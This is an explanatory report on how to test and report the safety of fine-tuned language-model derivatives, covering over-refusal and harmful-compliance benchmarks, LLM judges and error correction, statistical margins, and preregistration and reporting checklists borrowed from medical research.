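Test sets for over-refusal contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, one of the best known, has 250 of these and, for contrast, 200 harmful requests. The firm behind Base-7B-Support could add harmless questions from its own customers, such as how to cancel a dead relative's account.

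The uploader also needs to know whether the derivative can still hold a conversation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four chat models on tasks that included ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. Some of the resulting models also answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified many of these answers as unsafe. Under this classifier, the four-billion-parameter Qwen model that did best on ARC had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, compared with 27.0% for its base model. A single letter doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request, so a large part of this increase probably came from the model losing its ability to converse.

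To catch this problem, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. A high value suggests that the answers are incoherent. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the derivative's task, since a quiz model's users will mostly ask it quiz questions. Anyone can read 50 answers, and doing so would have exposed the one-letter problem just as well.

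Evaluators can also read too much into falling refusal rates. The *SafeTune* paper (2026), which describes a software library for auditing fine-tuned models, warns that lower refusal in its test models is not evidence of new hazardous knowledge. A derivative that agrees to write malware may produce code that doesn't work. Fraser and colleagues would like tests to grade how harmful the answers are as well as count refusals.

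### Repeating the runs

At most settings, a chat model gives a different answer each time, so testing each request only once can mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when given the same request again. The average rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Among requests that ever produced compliance, a user would need a median of two attempts to get it.

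Repeating each request therefore gives the uploader two figures to report: the average harmful-compliance rate and the share of requests that succeeded at least once. The two can differ widely. If a model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time, a user who tries it five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

Averaging several answers to each request also reduces noise, up to a point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case where requests range evenly from those a model always gets right to those it always gets wrong. Two answers per request cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds in this case, because the rest comes from the choice of requests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separated noise in the answers from noise in the choice of requests on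 real benchmarks, and found that controlled comparisons with averaged answers could detect differences several times smaller. Five answers to each of 440 requests still count as 440 observations, and an uploader who enters them as 2,200 will get a confidence interval that is too narrow.

Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to get a steadier score. Miller advises against it unless users will run the model that way, because it changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the noise from the choice of requests. Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama derivatives were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while their Mistral derivatives showed no clear effect. They recommend testing at every setting available to the user. For most uploaders, five runs at the recommended setting and a smaller check at a high temperature would be a reasonable compromise.

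### Checking the judge

With thousands of answers to score, most uploaders will use another language model as the judge. Searching the answers for refusal phrases such as "I can't help" is cheaper but much less reliable. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a keyword detector labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

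Judges have weaknesses too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them better at recognising explicit harms, such as violence, than bad advice in regulated fields, such as finance. In Han and Takahashi's audit, all three judges agreed on only 22.4% of items. When Han and Takahashi rescored the same answers with one judge at a time, a safety gain could become a loss.

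A comparison of two models is least reliable when the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges that do well on one model's outputs do worse on those of other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as J. For a refusal test, J is the share of compliant answers that the judge catches plus the share of refusals that it correctly passes, minus one. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and guessing gives a J of 0. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for a Qwen model's answers but only 0.09 for a Gemma model's. Applying the same correction to both models' scores can turn a real improvement into a confident finding of decline.

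People therefore need to label a sample of answers from the base model and another from the derivative, without knowing which model wrote each answer or how the judge scored it. Each sample should include extra answers that the judge marked as compliance, since these are usually rare. *Single Canonical Prompts* used 185 answers selected this way and found strong agreement between the judge and a human annotator, with a kappa of 0.86.

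The labels can also correct the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method that, for a refusal test, comes to this:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / J

The false-alarm rate is the share of true refusals that the judge marks as compliance. The method also widens the confidence interval to allow for the limited number of human labels. Fiedler warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. In that case, it is better to find another judge or score the answers by hand.

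### A worked comparison

Suppose the firm behind Base-7B-Support sends 440 harmful requests, once each, to both the derivative and Base-7B. Base-7B complies with 44 (10.0%) and the derivative complies with 97 (22.0%). These counts include 32 requests that both models comply with.

| | Derivative complies | Derivative refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base complies | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Base refuses | 65 | 331 | 396 |
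| Total | 97 | 343 | 440 |

Of the 440 requests, 65 succeeded only on the fine-tuned derivative and 12 only on the base model, so fine-tuning produced a net rise of 53 requests, or 12.0 points. Miller's paired method scores each request as +1 if only the derivative complied, −1 if only the base did, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is about 77/440 − (53/440)² = 0.160. Dividing by 440 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.9 points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 3.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is therefore about 8 to 16 points.

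If the firm had treated the two scores as unrelated, the margin would have been 4.8 points. Pairing narrows the margin because the models tend to comply with the same requests. Without pairing, the firm would need about 720 requests to reach the same precision. Pairing only requires the firm to keep each model's result for each request.

Showing that fine-tuning did no harm takes more data. A test may find no significant difference only because it was too small, so the firm should choose the largest acceptable rise in advance and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If the two models disagreed on 77 of 440 requests, as here, but equally often in each direction, the margin of error would be 3.9 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,700 requests.

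The 3.7-point margin gives the range in which the rise probably lies across a much larger pool of similar requests, treating the 440 as a random sample from that pool. It also accounts for randomness in the models' answers, since each model answered each request once. It does not cover other temperatures or different kinds of requests, such as long conversations or prompts written to defeat the safeguards.

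The margin also assumes that the requests are independent. If the firm adds Spanish translations, it will have 880 requests but still only 440 independent ones, because a model that refuses a request in English will often refuse it in Spanish. Miller found that for a maths test with the same questions in many languages, the correct standard error was almost twice the one that assumed independence. Python libraries such as *evalci* (2026) can account for this by grouping each request with its translations. *evalci* also corrects for testing many categories at once. Without this correction, about two of the 44 categories would show a significant change by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if fine-tuning had done nothing.

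The margin also doesn't include judge error, which could account for the whole rise. Suppose the judge catches 90% of compliant answers from both models, but wrongly flags 5% of the base's refusals and 18% of the derivative's, perhaps because the derivative refuses in an unusual style. The corrected rates would then be 5.9% for the base and 5.6% for the derivative. Two people could rule this out in perhaps a day by reading both models' answers to the 77 requests on which the verdicts differ, along with a random sample from the other 363.

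The training seed also affects the result. The firm retrains the derivative on the same data with a second seed, and this version carries out 119 requests, or 27.0%. The rise is now 17.0 points, which is outside the original interval. This isn't an error, because that interval describes only the first set of weights. If the firm publishes the first version, a rise of 12.0 points, give or take 3.7, is still the right result for its model card. But the firm can't say that its training data raise harmful compliance by 12 points, because that is a claim about every model the same recipe might produce.

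Two seeds are enough to detect this problem but not to measure it precisely. The average rise across the two is 14.5 points, and a standard 95% interval would extend about 32 points either side. With five seeds and the same spread, it would extend about 4.4 points either side. Both intervals account only for variation between seeds on these 440 requests.

Other projects have found similar instability. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a very small Turkish model trained three times on identical data. The three versions failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials on one test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured accuracy, not safety, and found that the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error on 1,000 questions.

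Retraining five times is realistic for a small adapter but not for a large model. It is unnecessary if the uploader makes claims only about the published weights. An uploader who trains several versions and publishes the safest should test that version again on fresh requests, because the lowest of five scores is likely to be partly luck.

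## How to register the evaluation plan before testing

An uploader can get a lucky score by choosing among tests, just as it can by choosing among model versions. Suppose fine-tuning really raised harmful compliance by 4 points, and the firm behind Base-7B-Support measures the rise on ten different sets of 440 similar requests. With a standard error of 1.9 points per set, as in the worked comparison above, the lowest of the ten measured rises will be only about 1 point on average. If the firm publishes only that result, its model card will mislead readers even though the figure is genuine.

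The firm need not intend to deceive anyone. People look harder for faults in a test that went badly, and they often find some. The problem extends beyond small uploaders. Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval* that recent model cards from some of the largest AI developers give very little information about whether the developer ran other benchmarks and left them out.

Before seeing any results, the uploader writes an evaluation plan covering the tests, weights, settings and scoring, and files it in a public, time-stamped record. Readers can then compare the model card with the plan to see what was left out. The uploader may still change the plan or add tests, but has to label the changes.

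### The medical journals' rule

In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would consider a clinical trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) set out the details. The rule covered trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005, and investigators with trials already under way had until 13 September to register them. Each entry had 20 fields, including the primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. The editors would treat an entry as inadequate if a field was blank or uninformative. Some drug companies had been writing "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name.

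The rule quickly led to many more registrations. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that the number of trials on the main US registry rose by 73% in under five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. A Japanese registry had a similar peak around September 2005, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, but then received fewer than 40 registrations a month for about two and a half years. Part of the surge was therefore probably a backlog of trials that had already begun. The counts show that researchers will fill in a form if publication depends on it, but they don't show how many did so before knowing their results.

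Zarin and colleagues found that companies left the primary outcome field blank for 24% of the 2,670 studies they registered in those months. These entries do nothing to prevent selective reporting, because the company can still choose its main result later.

Five years later, compliance varied widely between journals. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* examined trials published in November 2010. Registration numbers appeared in 38 of 39 trial reports in the journals whose editors had made the rule, but in only 95 of 190 in other journals that said they followed the same requirements. The editors' journals are prestigious and may attract better-run trials, but the gap suggests that someone needs to enforce a registration rule at publication.

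### Positive results before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for an effect of registration on trial results. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

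Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the share among the earlier trials. This is good evidence that the earlier investigators could have reported selectively, though it doesn't show that they did.

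Registration and publication date coincide exactly in this sample, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, which rules out tougher comparison treatments as the main explanation. Other possible explanations are that routine heart care had improved, making it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and that the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the link causal.

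Late registration weakens the comparison further. The US registry opened only in 2000, as Ganguli notes in *A Question of Quality*, but 18 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before then, some as early as 1991. Most of these investigators must therefore have registered after they began enrolling patients. Their entries could still have been useful, because investigators in a blinded trial do not know who received the drug until the end, so a plan registered halfway through can still precede the results. An entry made after the results are known lacks this benefit, and Kaplan and Irvin found that many of the older trials had such entries. The plan for evaluating a derivative must also be registered before anyone has seen a score.

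Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement called a Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the results are known. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Less selective publication and fewer false positives could plausibly explain the difference. However, researchers chose their format, and those who chose Registered Reports may have been testing less certain ideas. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of registering a plan from the effect of a promise to publish.

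None of these studies assigned registration at random, and all of them counted positive results rather than wrong ones. The main reason to register model tests is therefore that it lets readers see what a report leaves out. Nobody has measured how much registration would change model cards.

### A registry entry for a derivative

An entry for a derivative can borrow from the 20 fields for trials and from the template for language-model experiments in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026). The registry would add an entry number and the date, and the uploader would fill in the rest.

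| Field | What the uploader enters | Entry for Base-7B-Support |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the files to test or, before training, the rule for choosing a version | The version saved at the end of training; hash to follow before testing |
| Base model | Exact version and hash | Base-7B, version 1.0, with its hash |
| Prior knowledge | Every safety result already seen for this derivative or earlier versions of it | One earlier version tested on 50 other requests; 9 compliant answers |
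| Tests | Name, version, language and number of requests | 440 SORRY-Bench requests and 250 harmless XSTest requests, in English |
| Main result | One figure and its formula | Harmful-compliance rate of the derivative minus that of Base-7B |
| Settings | Prompt template, standing instructions, temperature, length limit, precision | The settings recommended to users, with temperature 0.7, for both models |
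| Judge | Model, version, instructions and human check | A named judge model; two people label 200 answers from each model |
| Number of runs | Answers per request | Five from each model |
| Invalid answers | How to treat empty or garbled output | Rerun once, then report separately |
| Stopping rule | When testing ends | After all 6,900 answers, with no look at the scores before then |
| Decision rule | What would count as acceptable | The whole 95% interval for the rise lies below 5 points |
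| Publication date | When all the results will appear, good or bad | On the day of upload, and by 1 March 2027 at the latest |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, so the uploader cannot later swap in a safer version without readers noticing. An adapter needs one hash for itself and one for the base weights. A quantized copy is a different file, so it needs its own line in the plan. If training has not finished, no hash exists yet, so the plan needs a rule for choosing the version that is precise enough for an outsider to apply. Thomas and colleagues ask for the same precision when researchers register an experiment on an unreleased model.

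The most important item to register is the main result, the one figure that will support the firm's claim. The plan above will produce dozens of figures once the firm breaks them down by category, and the firm may publish them all, but it has to choose the main one in advance. The stopping rule also makes it harder to pass by chance. Suppose the true rise is exactly 5 points, the most the firm will accept. A single test with a 95% interval would wrongly pass the derivative about 2.5% of the time. If the firm checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first pass, that probability increases to about 7%.

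Evaluators often leave out the decision rule. An AI testing programme in Singapore asked participants to publish their pass thresholds. The developer of PRML, a registration tool, read 29 case studies from the programme and reported on the funding site Manifund that a reader could work out the rule for passing in only three.

Software should reject blank fields and check that hashes and test versions exist. A person would still have to catch entries such as "standard safety benchmarks", which are no more informative than "investigational drug". The registry should also show every plan from the same uploader for the same lineage, including abandoned ones. Otherwise a firm could register ten plans and link only to the one with the best results. Registering more than once can be legitimate. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists two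 registered rounds for two of its three test worlds, and its headline results come from the second round, which used a revised prompt. Readers can take that into account because both rounds are on record.

### The test-first problem

A large trial takes years, so investigators who register at the start cannot know how it will end. A model test can take minutes and costs very little. Lo (2026) made 9,945 calls to three commercial models for $57.01 in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*. At that price per call, the 6,900 answers in the plan above would cost about $40. The firm could run many tests in private, drop those that went badly, register the rest and run them again an hour later, and its time stamps would still show registration before testing.

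A time stamp proves that a document existed by a certain moment, but not what its author already knew. In some studies, even the order of events is unclear. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes its plan as time-stamped before the preprint went online, which does not establish whether the plan came before the analysis. For *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers recorded the time in a private repository and acknowledge that no independent party time-stamped the plan.

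*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) offers stronger evidence. For one series of tests, the decision rules were added to the repository 18 seconds before the main run began, and the run's log contains the identifier of that version. Faking this order would have required fabricating hours of output. But such a log cannot rule out an earlier, unrecorded run.

PRML has the same limitation. It hashes a plan with nine fields and gets a time stamp from an independent authority. Its developer claims only that the time stamp proves the criteria came before the run, but it proves this only for the run the uploader chose to show. The developer is seeking money to link each plan to evidence from the run itself.

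### What could make a registration more convincing

Researchers who use language models to analyse data can keep changing the prompt until the model gives the answer they want. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register their prompts, settings and analysis, then run them on the first eligible model released after registration.

They tried 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks where they knew the effect was absent. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it produced a false effect of at least 3 percentage points. With the next model, the false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) on one task and 32 of 44 (72.7%) on the other. They then registered their own experiment, and the effect disappeared in six of seven cases. The median wait for a new model would have been 10.3 days.

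These figures probably overstate the benefit of waiting for a new model. In the second task, models compared 100 pairs of days and judged which day's meals contained fewer calories. The second day was the true answer in about 50% of pairs, and a result counted as a hack if the model chose that day in at least 53%. Random guessing would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of lucky results would disappear in any independent retest, even one on the same model. That is close to the 72.7% the team found.

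The equivalent for a derivative is to register before training starts. Registering during training is too late, because the uploader could test a version saved near the end, which will usually score much like the finished model. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* proposes registering predictive models in two parts, the first before training. This would suit derivatives, because the uploader could register the plan first and add the weights hash once training ends. However, the registry would have to trust the uploader about when training took place. Unlike the release date of an OpenAI model, the date when Base-7B-Support was trained is known only to the firm.

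The registry could also issue a random seed after the firm lodges its plan. The seed would select, say, 440 requests from a pool of 10,000 and fix the randomness in the model's answers. Because the firm could not know the selection in advance, luck in an earlier private run would not carry over to the published result. In the example at the start of this section, the firm would have to replace its luckiest set of requests with a new one, which would show a rise of about 4 points on average. However, a firm could still choose types of test that suit its model, for example by leaving out long conversations if it knows its derivative fails in them.

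*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) used a related method in two of its three studies, committing to secret seeds before testing and revealing them afterwards. Readers can check that the seeds did not change, but they have to trust that nobody tried several before committing to one. A seed from the registry would remove that doubt.

The strongest remedy is for an independent evaluator to test the model on requests the uploader has never seen. The uploader cannot try them in advance, and the evaluator has less reason to choose flattering ones. With open weights, the evaluator can run the model on its own machines without sending the requests to anyone else. But someone has to write the requests, keep them secret and pay for the computing. The evaluator also has to publish the number of submissions, because an uploader who submits ten versions and releases the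 best one is again selecting for luck.

Logging every run is a less demanding option. *Hard to Fool* (2026) describes a quantitative finance research system that records every trial, including crashes. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so editing, removing or reordering a record breaks the chain. An uploader using such a system could not delete a bad run undetected, but could still copy the weights to another computer and test them there first.

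For most uploaders, combining a seed from the registry with a log would give the most protection for the effort, since software can handle both. Together they prevent uploaders from picking a seed that gives favorable results or deleting runs. An uploader could still leave out a type of test that the model is known to fail. Preventing that takes either an outside evaluator or a standard set of tests that the uploader does not choose.

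### PREP-Eval and the lapses researchers have disclosed

*PREP-Eval* is a step-by-step protocol for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase, before collecting the data. At the end of the sixth, they complete the registration with a report that explains any departures from the plan. They may keep the registration private or share it only with a review board. Carro and colleagues work through several examples, including a customer-service agent much like Base-7B-Support.

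The protocol would need two changes before it could support public safety claims. It lets evaluators adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the data, which is sensible for research but would let an uploader choose a different main result after seeing the scores. It also has no repository of its own. Reuel and colleagues likewise leave preregistration to separate systems, and the PRML developer notes that the preregistration field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in their collection.

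Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages people from testing first and registering the finished work afterward, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan. This deters medical investigators, who cannot repeat years of work to match a revised plan, but it is a weak deterrent for an uploader, who can run the revised plan for another $40.

Researchers who register AI experiments also find it hard to keep to their plans. Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, deposited a plan with third-party snapshots before generating the random seeds for 60 small AI systems. The plan was to start evaluating only after all 60 had finished training, but the software evaluated each system as it finished. Marincat therefore saw outcomes before correcting a count in one of the study's files and issuing the final verdict. Some records needed to check the process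 afterwards were also missing.

Other lapses involved the plan itself. Lo published a dated list of changes, including several parts of the plan that were never carried out, such as a simple baseline and a test of consumer products. The first of the three studies in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* had no registered rule for a confirmatory test. The third plan in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* came after the results of the first two studies, so the researchers already knew which direction to expect.

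Careful researchers chose to disclose these lapses, so we can't infer from them how common lapses are, but they show why the entry above has a field for prior knowledge. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) is a good example of how to fill it in. Its registration states that three training runs took place before the plan was frozen and ten afterwards. This is more useful than a "no data collected" checkbox, because pilot runs are a normal part of setting up a test and are easy to forget when answering a yes-or-no question.

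### Which derivatives are worth registering

Registering a plan costs little money, but it takes time to write the plan and for others to read it. Finding people to read it may be the harder part. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years.

Registration is also less necessary for open models than for drugs, because outsiders can repeat a model's tests much more easily than a clinical trial. Someone who suspects that a firm left out a bad result can download the derivative and run the missing test. For a popular derivative and a public benchmark, an independent test on fresh requests is better evidence than a registered plan. Registration is most useful when other people will rely on the uploader's own results or cannot easily reproduce them.

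| Derivative or test | Suitable registration |
|---|---|
| Hobbyist's adapter with few users and no safety claim | None; a basic safety result would be more useful than a plan |
| Derivative whose card claims it is as safe as its base model, or safer | Short standard entry, with a seed from the registry and a log of runs |
| Derivative for health, law or finance, or one that a buyer will judge by the uploader's results | Full entry before training, plus unseen tests run by someone else |
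| Test with human raters, secret requests or expensive software tasks | Full entry, since few outsiders could repeat it |

Most derivatives belong in the first row. Their uploaders rarely document safety, and if asked for both a plan and a test, they would probably provide neither.

Carro and colleagues advise against using their full protocol for work on very short timelines, for purely exploratory work, or for routine tests with settled methods. A refusal benchmark on a new adapter should not be treated as routine, because uploaders can choose from many benchmarks, judges and temperatures, which makes selective reporting possible. The registry could remove most of this choice by publishing a default plan with fixed tests, settings and scoring. Uploaders would then need to supply only the weights hash and a publication date, and explain any departures from the default.

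## How to report the results: checklists and structured records

A registered plan commits an uploader to specific measurements, but readers depend on the report the uploader writes afterwards. Checklists are the usual remedy for incomplete reports. Researchers in medicine and biology have used them since the 1990s and have run randomised trials to test whether they make reports more complete.

### What happened when journals asked for checklists

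CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised clinical trials. It covers, for example, how the investigators assigned patients to treatments and chose the number of patients. It appeared in 1996, and by 2012 more than 600 journals had endorsed it. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Reports in these journals were 81% more likely, for instance, to describe how the investigators kept the next treatment assignment hidden from whoever was enrolling patients.

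The review is weak evidence that the checklist caused the improvement. None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals that endorse CONSORT may attract better-written papers. Three of the review's five authors also led the group that produces CONSORT. But endorsement could mean as little as a recommendation in a journal's instructions to authors, so the review may understate what a stricter policy would achieve.

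*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) gave a clearer answer about one such policy. It tested a request to complete ARRIVE, a checklist for animal studies with 20 items divided into 38 smaller ones. In the trial, the journal PLOS ONE randomly assigned 1,689 submitted manuscripts to its normal process or to the checklist request. Authors in the request group had to complete the checklist, giving the page on which they had dealt with each item, before their manuscript could go forward, but nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

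The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. None met all 38 items, and the median paper met 37% of the relevant items without the request and 40% with it. Only one item improved significantly, a description of how the animals were kept, such as their food and lighting, which rose from 52% to 74% of papers. The request also added three days to the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office.

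The trial could reliably detect only large changes in individual items, such as a rise from 30% to 50%. Reporting was at least slightly better on 29 of the 38 items, so the request may have had a small general effect. But the shares for blinding, where whoever measures the results does not know which animals got the treatment, were almost identical at 18.8% and 19.2%.

Nature and its sister journals had more success. From May 2013 they required authors of life-science papers to complete a checklist while revising their manuscripts. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change with papers on similar topics in other journals. Trained assessors checked whether each animal study covered randomisation, blinding, sample size calculation, and any animals left out of the analysis. The number of Nature papers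 covering all four rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16%). In the other journals, the number was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after.

The comparison journals make it unlikely that reporting was improving everywhere. Two other studies support this. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared Nature with Cell, although it found no significant change in how often either journal reported the animals' sex. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* used software to score papers and found that Nature's average rose by nearly two points within a few years. The average for PNAS, which had published several articles calling for more rigour, rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

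Much of Nature's improvement came from authors disclosing that they had skipped a step, which the assessors counted as reporting the item. After the change, 42 papers reported blinding and another 73 stated that there had been none. For sample size, 27 papers reported a calculation and 90 stated that none was done. Before the change, almost no papers contained such disclosures.

The share of papers reporting blinding also rose, from 4% to 23%. Authors filled in the form at the revision stage, after most of the experiments were over, so the rise probably came from researchers who had always used blinding but never thought to mention it, rather than from a change in how they worked.

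### Why some checklists work better than others

The Nature and PLOS ONE policies differed in several ways, including the length of the form, its timing and the kind of journal, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Smaller trials have tested some of the possible reasons separately.

The most promising approach is to check the completed checklist against the text. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this approach with 24 manuscripts, all submitted to the journal BMJ Open with a completed CONSORT checklist. Even so, the manuscripts adequately reported only about 4.6 of eight core items on average. For half of them, a researcher who knew CONSORT well looked for each item in the text and sent the authors specific requests for whatever was missing, with examples. After revision,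 those papers adequately reported an average of 7.0 items, compared with 5.7 in the other half. After adjusting for starting scores, the difference was 1.4 items, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 2.6.

One person did all the checking, at a single journal, and the estimate is imprecise. Checking took an average of 87 minutes per paper. Still, the comparison was randomised with blinded assessors, and the checking produced a larger improvement than any of the less labour-intensive methods.

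Reminding peer reviewers is much cheaper, but it made little difference in two trials. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested an email to reviewers listing the ten most important and worst-reported items. Among 243 reports of trial results, papers whose reviewers got the email covered 69% of the items, against 67% for the rest. Among 178 published trial plans, both groups covered about 46%. *A survey exploring biomedical editors' perceptions of editorial interventions to improve adherence* found that editors generally expected checks by trained staff to work best and thought that ordinary peer reviewers should not have to do them.

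Helping authors earlier has not clearly worked either. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) gave authors writing templates with the checklist items built in, but found no reliable evidence that the templates made papers more complete than telling authors which checklist to use (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*).

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and the share of accepted papers with published code rose that year from about a half to about three-quarters. The conference began encouraging authors to release code at the same time, so the checklist may explain little of the increase. The current checklist asks authors to answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and a short justification. Answering "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection, which should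 make authors more willing to answer honestly.

The nearest thing to a trial of model cards is a laboratory study by Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. They built DocML, a panel that sits beside a data scientist's code and displays the sections of a model card. It explains each section, links to good examples and warns users if they export a card with empty sections. Sixteen people, eight of them using DocML, had about 40 minutes to work on two models and their documentation. Three of the DocML users added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, while none of the other eight people did.

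A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The researchers had also just told the participants about model cards, so the study could not measure how well the panel reminds people who have forgotten them. DocML did not make the documentation more accurate. The cards contained three planted errors, and the eight people with the panel fixed nine in total, while those without it fixed ten.

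The evidence therefore supports having someone check the form, but gives little support to reminders. There is less direct evidence on whether a form should ask for content instead of a tick, but the eight-item trial gives good reason to do so. Authors in that trial ticked items, or gave page numbers for items, that their papers did not adequately report. If the form asks for the number being reported, the author cannot complete it without disclosing something. Compulsory headings alone are not enough, since the sections under them in Hugging Face's dataset cards are mostly empty.

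### What published AI results leave out

Test results for AI models are short enough to fit in such boxes, but developers rarely publish the details needed to fill them in. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues applied their Evaluation Cards system to 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results covered 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% of which lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test.

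The standard was low, as the system checked ordinary tests for only two settings, temperature and maximum answer length. Temperature was missing for 93.9% of combinations and maximum length for 95.6%. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also needed a description of the test plan and its limits, and all of them lacked both.

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both developers and independent evaluators, developers had supplied none of the basic settings, while independent evaluators had supplied 16.6% of them on average. The benchmarks were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information that the system looks for.

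Some of these settings may exist in a paper or a log that the system did not read, so the figures describe what a reader can easily find. The figures also depend on the counting method. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that model providers disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time in a related database, which is well above 6% but still low. Neither figure is strong evidence about derivatives, because the collection that Reuel and colleagues used leans towards the largest models and English-language tests.

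Readers can rarely compare one report with another, because only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. Where different organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Differences this large appeared in only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporter, presumably because many of those pairs had no metric in common. The 5% threshold also does not account for sampling error, so some of the differences on small tests could be noise.

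Scores can also differ because of the testing software. According to IBM Research, scores on supposedly the same test can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Hugging Face researchers investigated conflicting scores for a Llama model on a general-knowledge benchmark and found that the testers had run and graded it with different programs. Reporting the temperature and length limit would not have revealed this, so a record also needs the program's name and version.

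### Three formats and a standard

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a shared file format and a public database for test results. Each result becomes one structured file that records who produced the result and how, which model they tested, what settings they used, and how to read the score. Evaluators can attach the model's answer to every request. Converters create the file from the output of three common testing programs. By June 2026, the database covered 22,235 models.

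The format lets evaluators leave fields blank, and the database can mark them as missing. Contributors cannot delete a record or quietly overwrite it, and if two records conflict, both stay visible. Evaluation Cards draws on this database and shows readers the gaps. Its website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, says that it will never estimate a missing score and that the absence of a safety benchmark result is informative.

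That is a sensible rule for a database, but a reader who sees a blank next to a safety test can't tell whether the uploader never ran it or ran it and disliked the result. The safety card template that Chae and colleagues propose is clearer because it has a section for whatever the developer did not evaluate or tested too little, and a list of common gaps to tick, such as safety in other languages. It also covers a model's origins in much more detail than the other formats do, including any AI models that generated its training data.

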